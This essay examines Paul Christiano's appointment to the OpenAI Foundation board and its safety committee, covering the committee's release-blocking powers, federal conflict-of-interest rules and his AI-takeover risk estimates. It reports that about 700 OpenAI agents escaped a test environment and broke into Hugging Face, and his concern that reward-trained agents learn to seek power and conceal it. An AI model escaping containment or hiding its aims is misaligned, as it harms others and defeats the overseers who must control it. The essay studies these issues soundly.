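OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its plans. The Foundation kept 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint and replace the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models, and has "an effective approval right" over what the company does in that area. It can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its members must base these decisions only on OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that very capable AI benefits everyone, and may not consider shareholders' profits.

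The committee's chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that it already had most of these powers. He later testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its questions had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganization, quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter reported no pushback. These delays show that the committee has real influence, though the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

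Stopping a release may also be too late to prevent harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that about 700 of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI hadn't yet released some of the models involved. The committee's oversight of "model development" should cover such tests, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it interprets that phrase, or whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and its members work part-time. In *OpenAI*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, Tyler Whitmer worried that commercial pressure would keep the members from using their powers. Christiano knows enough to challenge the company's technical evidence, which should help, but he can't do a whole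 staff's work himself.

The Foundation also had a year from the reorganization to appoint at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter was the only one until Christiano joined, about seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI had said in *Our structure* that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the nonprofit's board, which suggested that someone would leave the company's board. Instead the Foundation recruited a newcomer, and its other directors continued to serve on both boards.

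### The conflict-of-interest rules

In a footnote to its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that Christiano, as a government adviser, would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) describes a narrower recusal, from government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations. That would have allowed him to continue testing Anthropic's models or Chinese ones, which the Foundation's wording rules out.

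The Foundation did not name the law behind the recusal. The main federal rule is section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute. In general, it bars an official from a piece of government work if all of these are true:

1. The official would take part personally and substantially. Giving advice can be enough.
2. The work is a "particular matter", meaning that it focuses on specific parties or on an identifiable group, such as one industry. Broad policy that affects many different interests doesn't count.
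3. The work would directly and predictably affect the finances of the official, the official's spouse or minor child, or certain others, including any organization where the official is a director.

Christiano has said that he owned no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and owns none now, but the law treats the Foundation's financial interests as his own while he is a director. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. A government test of an OpenAI model could clearly affect that stake. The effect of testing a competitor's model is less clear, but the center's reports on Chinese models have used OpenAI's models for comparison, and a bad result for a competitor might help OpenAI. Staying out of every evaluation avoids arguments over whether each one presents a conflict.

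Section 208 also applies while an official negotiates for an outside position, so Christiano's duty to withdraw from OpenAI matters would have started when he and the Foundation began serious talks, some time before 9 September. Neither has said when those talks began. The center published assessments of two Chinese models in July, though no source shows that he worked on them or that the talks had begun by then.

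The rules are somewhat looser for "special government employees", whom agencies appoint to work no more than 130 days in any 365. They include many part-time advisers. Section 208 still covers them, though members of formal advisory committees can get a waiver more easily. The center is not such a committee. A regular official generally can't represent an outside organization before any federal agency. For a special employee, that ban covers only matters the person has worked on and, after more than 60 days of service in a year, other matters involving specific parties that are pending at the same agency. The law against taking outside pay for government work doesn't apply to special employees. No published source shows which category Christiano was in, but he was also running the Alignment Research Center, which makes a part-time appointment likely.

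Even with a recusal, Christiano still knows what he learned in government. Companies that compete with OpenAI had given the center access to unreleased models. Federal rules forbid officials to disclose trade secrets or use confidential information for private benefit, but he may still find it hard to ignore what he knows when the committee discusses whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. The Foundation's announcement does not address this problem.

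### What remained of the government job

In April 2024 the Commerce Department had hired Christiano mainly to design and conduct tests of frontier models. Without evaluations, he could not do that job, but he could still help the center occasionally by advising on statistics, general testing methods and work with foreign institutes. Advice on how to calculate a margin of error is probably safe, but guidance on the safeguards that frontier developers should adopt might be off limits because it would affect only a few companies, including OpenAI.

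Sources disagree about whether he still worked at the center. On the day of the announcement, the OpenAI Foundation used the present tense for his advisory role and Axios used the past tense. Financial News reported that he had left the center but was still a senior technical adviser at a government safety office in the Commerce Department. The center is itself the department's AI safety office, so this may be a garbled way of saying that he had given up his earlier post and stayed on as an adviser. The Foundation's account is the best evidence, because the Foundation needed to know about his government work to describe the recusal, and there would have been little reason for a recusal if he had already left.

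Christiano was most likely still an adviser on 9 September, but no public source establishes whether he is one in December 2026. In November the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center and mentioned his government work only in the past tense, while wrongly calling him the former head of the whole institute. He spoke as a private citizen to make clear that he wasn't giving the OpenAI board's views, so this doesn't show that he had left the government. ABC News carried an Associated Press report that month of departures from the center, but it isn't evidence about him in particular.

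### His reasons and his estimates

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term". He thought AI might soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would make further improvements. If that loop is strong enough, he wrote, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so. He called the evidence for this very uncertain and thought full automation could take from several months to several years.

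Christiano's other premise was that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might teach them to seek power and hide what they are doing when this raises their score. He thought recent incidents had shown that this worry was not just theoretical. He did not believe the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", but said that joining did not mean he endorsed the company's safety practices.

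In a footnote he put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He gave higher figures in November, but for different outcomes and under different conditions.

| When | Estimate | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, 9 September | 4% in one year, 15% in three | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | None; "all-things-considered" |
| Hinton Lectures, November | "maybe 20 percent" within a year | Ordinary life becomes impossible because of death, enslavement or collateral damage | None stated |
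| Hinton Lectures, November | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| Podcast, 16 November | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year | AI takeover | None; "significantly more than" 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that slow them much |
| Podcast, 16 November | "maybe a 1/3 chance" within a year | Superintelligence, whether or not people keep control of it | No slowdown |

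The lecture figures come from Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*. The 20 percent figure is higher than the podcast figure partly because it includes collateral damage, which people could suffer even if AI never took over.

The two September figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. A steady 4 percent a year would add up to about 11.5 percent over three years. To reach 15 percent, the second and third years would have to average nearly 6 percent each. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs and said he had no model that produced precise or stable estimates.

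It is harder to say how much his view changed by November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned his comparison, "more like" 10 percent than 1, into a single figure. But 4 percent is also closer to 10 than to 1 in ratio, since it is four times 1 and 10 is only two and a half times 4. He probably did become more worried, because he cited as new evidence hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and a finding by METR, which grew out of his own research center, that AI progress had sped up. His 2023 estimate of a 22 percent chance of a takeover had no deadline, whereas by November 2026 he was talking about the next 6 to 12 months.

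### Arguments about the move

Financial News described the appointment as one of a series of hires that critics saw as an attempt to influence regulation. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, had joined OpenAI in July, and Anthropic had appointed a former deputy White House chief of staff as a director. The same article reported that Christiano had once lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Someone with friends at both companies might treat both fairly, but outsiders could reasonably want more than his own assurance that he would.

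Wilkins argued that Christiano's position contradicted his warnings, and asked why people who believe AI could wipe out humanity don't spend all their time trying to stop it. This is a weak argument against joining a committee that can halt releases. It would be a good argument if Christiano stayed on while the committee let dangerous releases through, or if the danger came from research inside the company that the committee couldn't stop. The second possibility is important because Christiano expects AI research to accelerate inside the companies before the public sees the results.

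Alignment researchers who discussed the appointment online were divided. One resigned from Constellation, a research center where many AI safety researchers work, because Christiano had so much influence on its strategy. This researcher argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety community, and that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the researcher, to act with too little integrity. The researcher also argued that Christiano would now be unable to discuss the companies honestly. Another participant thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and speak less freely, as Christiano had already done in government, while others stayed independent.

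Critics also asked about the agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. He confirmed that he had signed the company's standard terms, which restricted criticism of it, and had never addressed this publicly, but he disputed one critic's reading of the terms. The restrictions probably had little effect on his government work, because OpenAI said in May 2024, a month after he started, that it was releasing former employees from them. It is still fair to criticize his silence, because an official who tests a company's products should disclose a promise not to criticize it. He may have told NIST's ethics officials privately.

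So far he has continued to speak out while on the board. In November he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin reports that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the problem would take at least months. He admitted that few people shared his view. An official captured by the industry would be unlikely to ask it to stop its most valuable research.

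Christiano's return to OpenAI in a senior role makes Senator Cruz's 2024 complaint about closeness to industry, which cited Christiano's earlier job there, look stronger than it did at the time. An official who hopes to return to a company has a reason to go easy on it, but nobody has produced evidence that Christiano hoped for this in 2024 or did OpenAI any favors. Outsiders can't check how the center treated OpenAI in the 21 months after the o1 report of December 2024, because no full evaluation of an American model was published in that time.

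His recent statements also show that people were right in 2024 to think he cared most about AI takeover. They don't show that this priority distorted the institute's work, which in public was mostly about weapons and hacking. Some of what he now says is easier to check than his 2023 forecasts. For example, AI agents did break into Hugging Face, and even people who think a takeover very unlikely can investigate how they did it.
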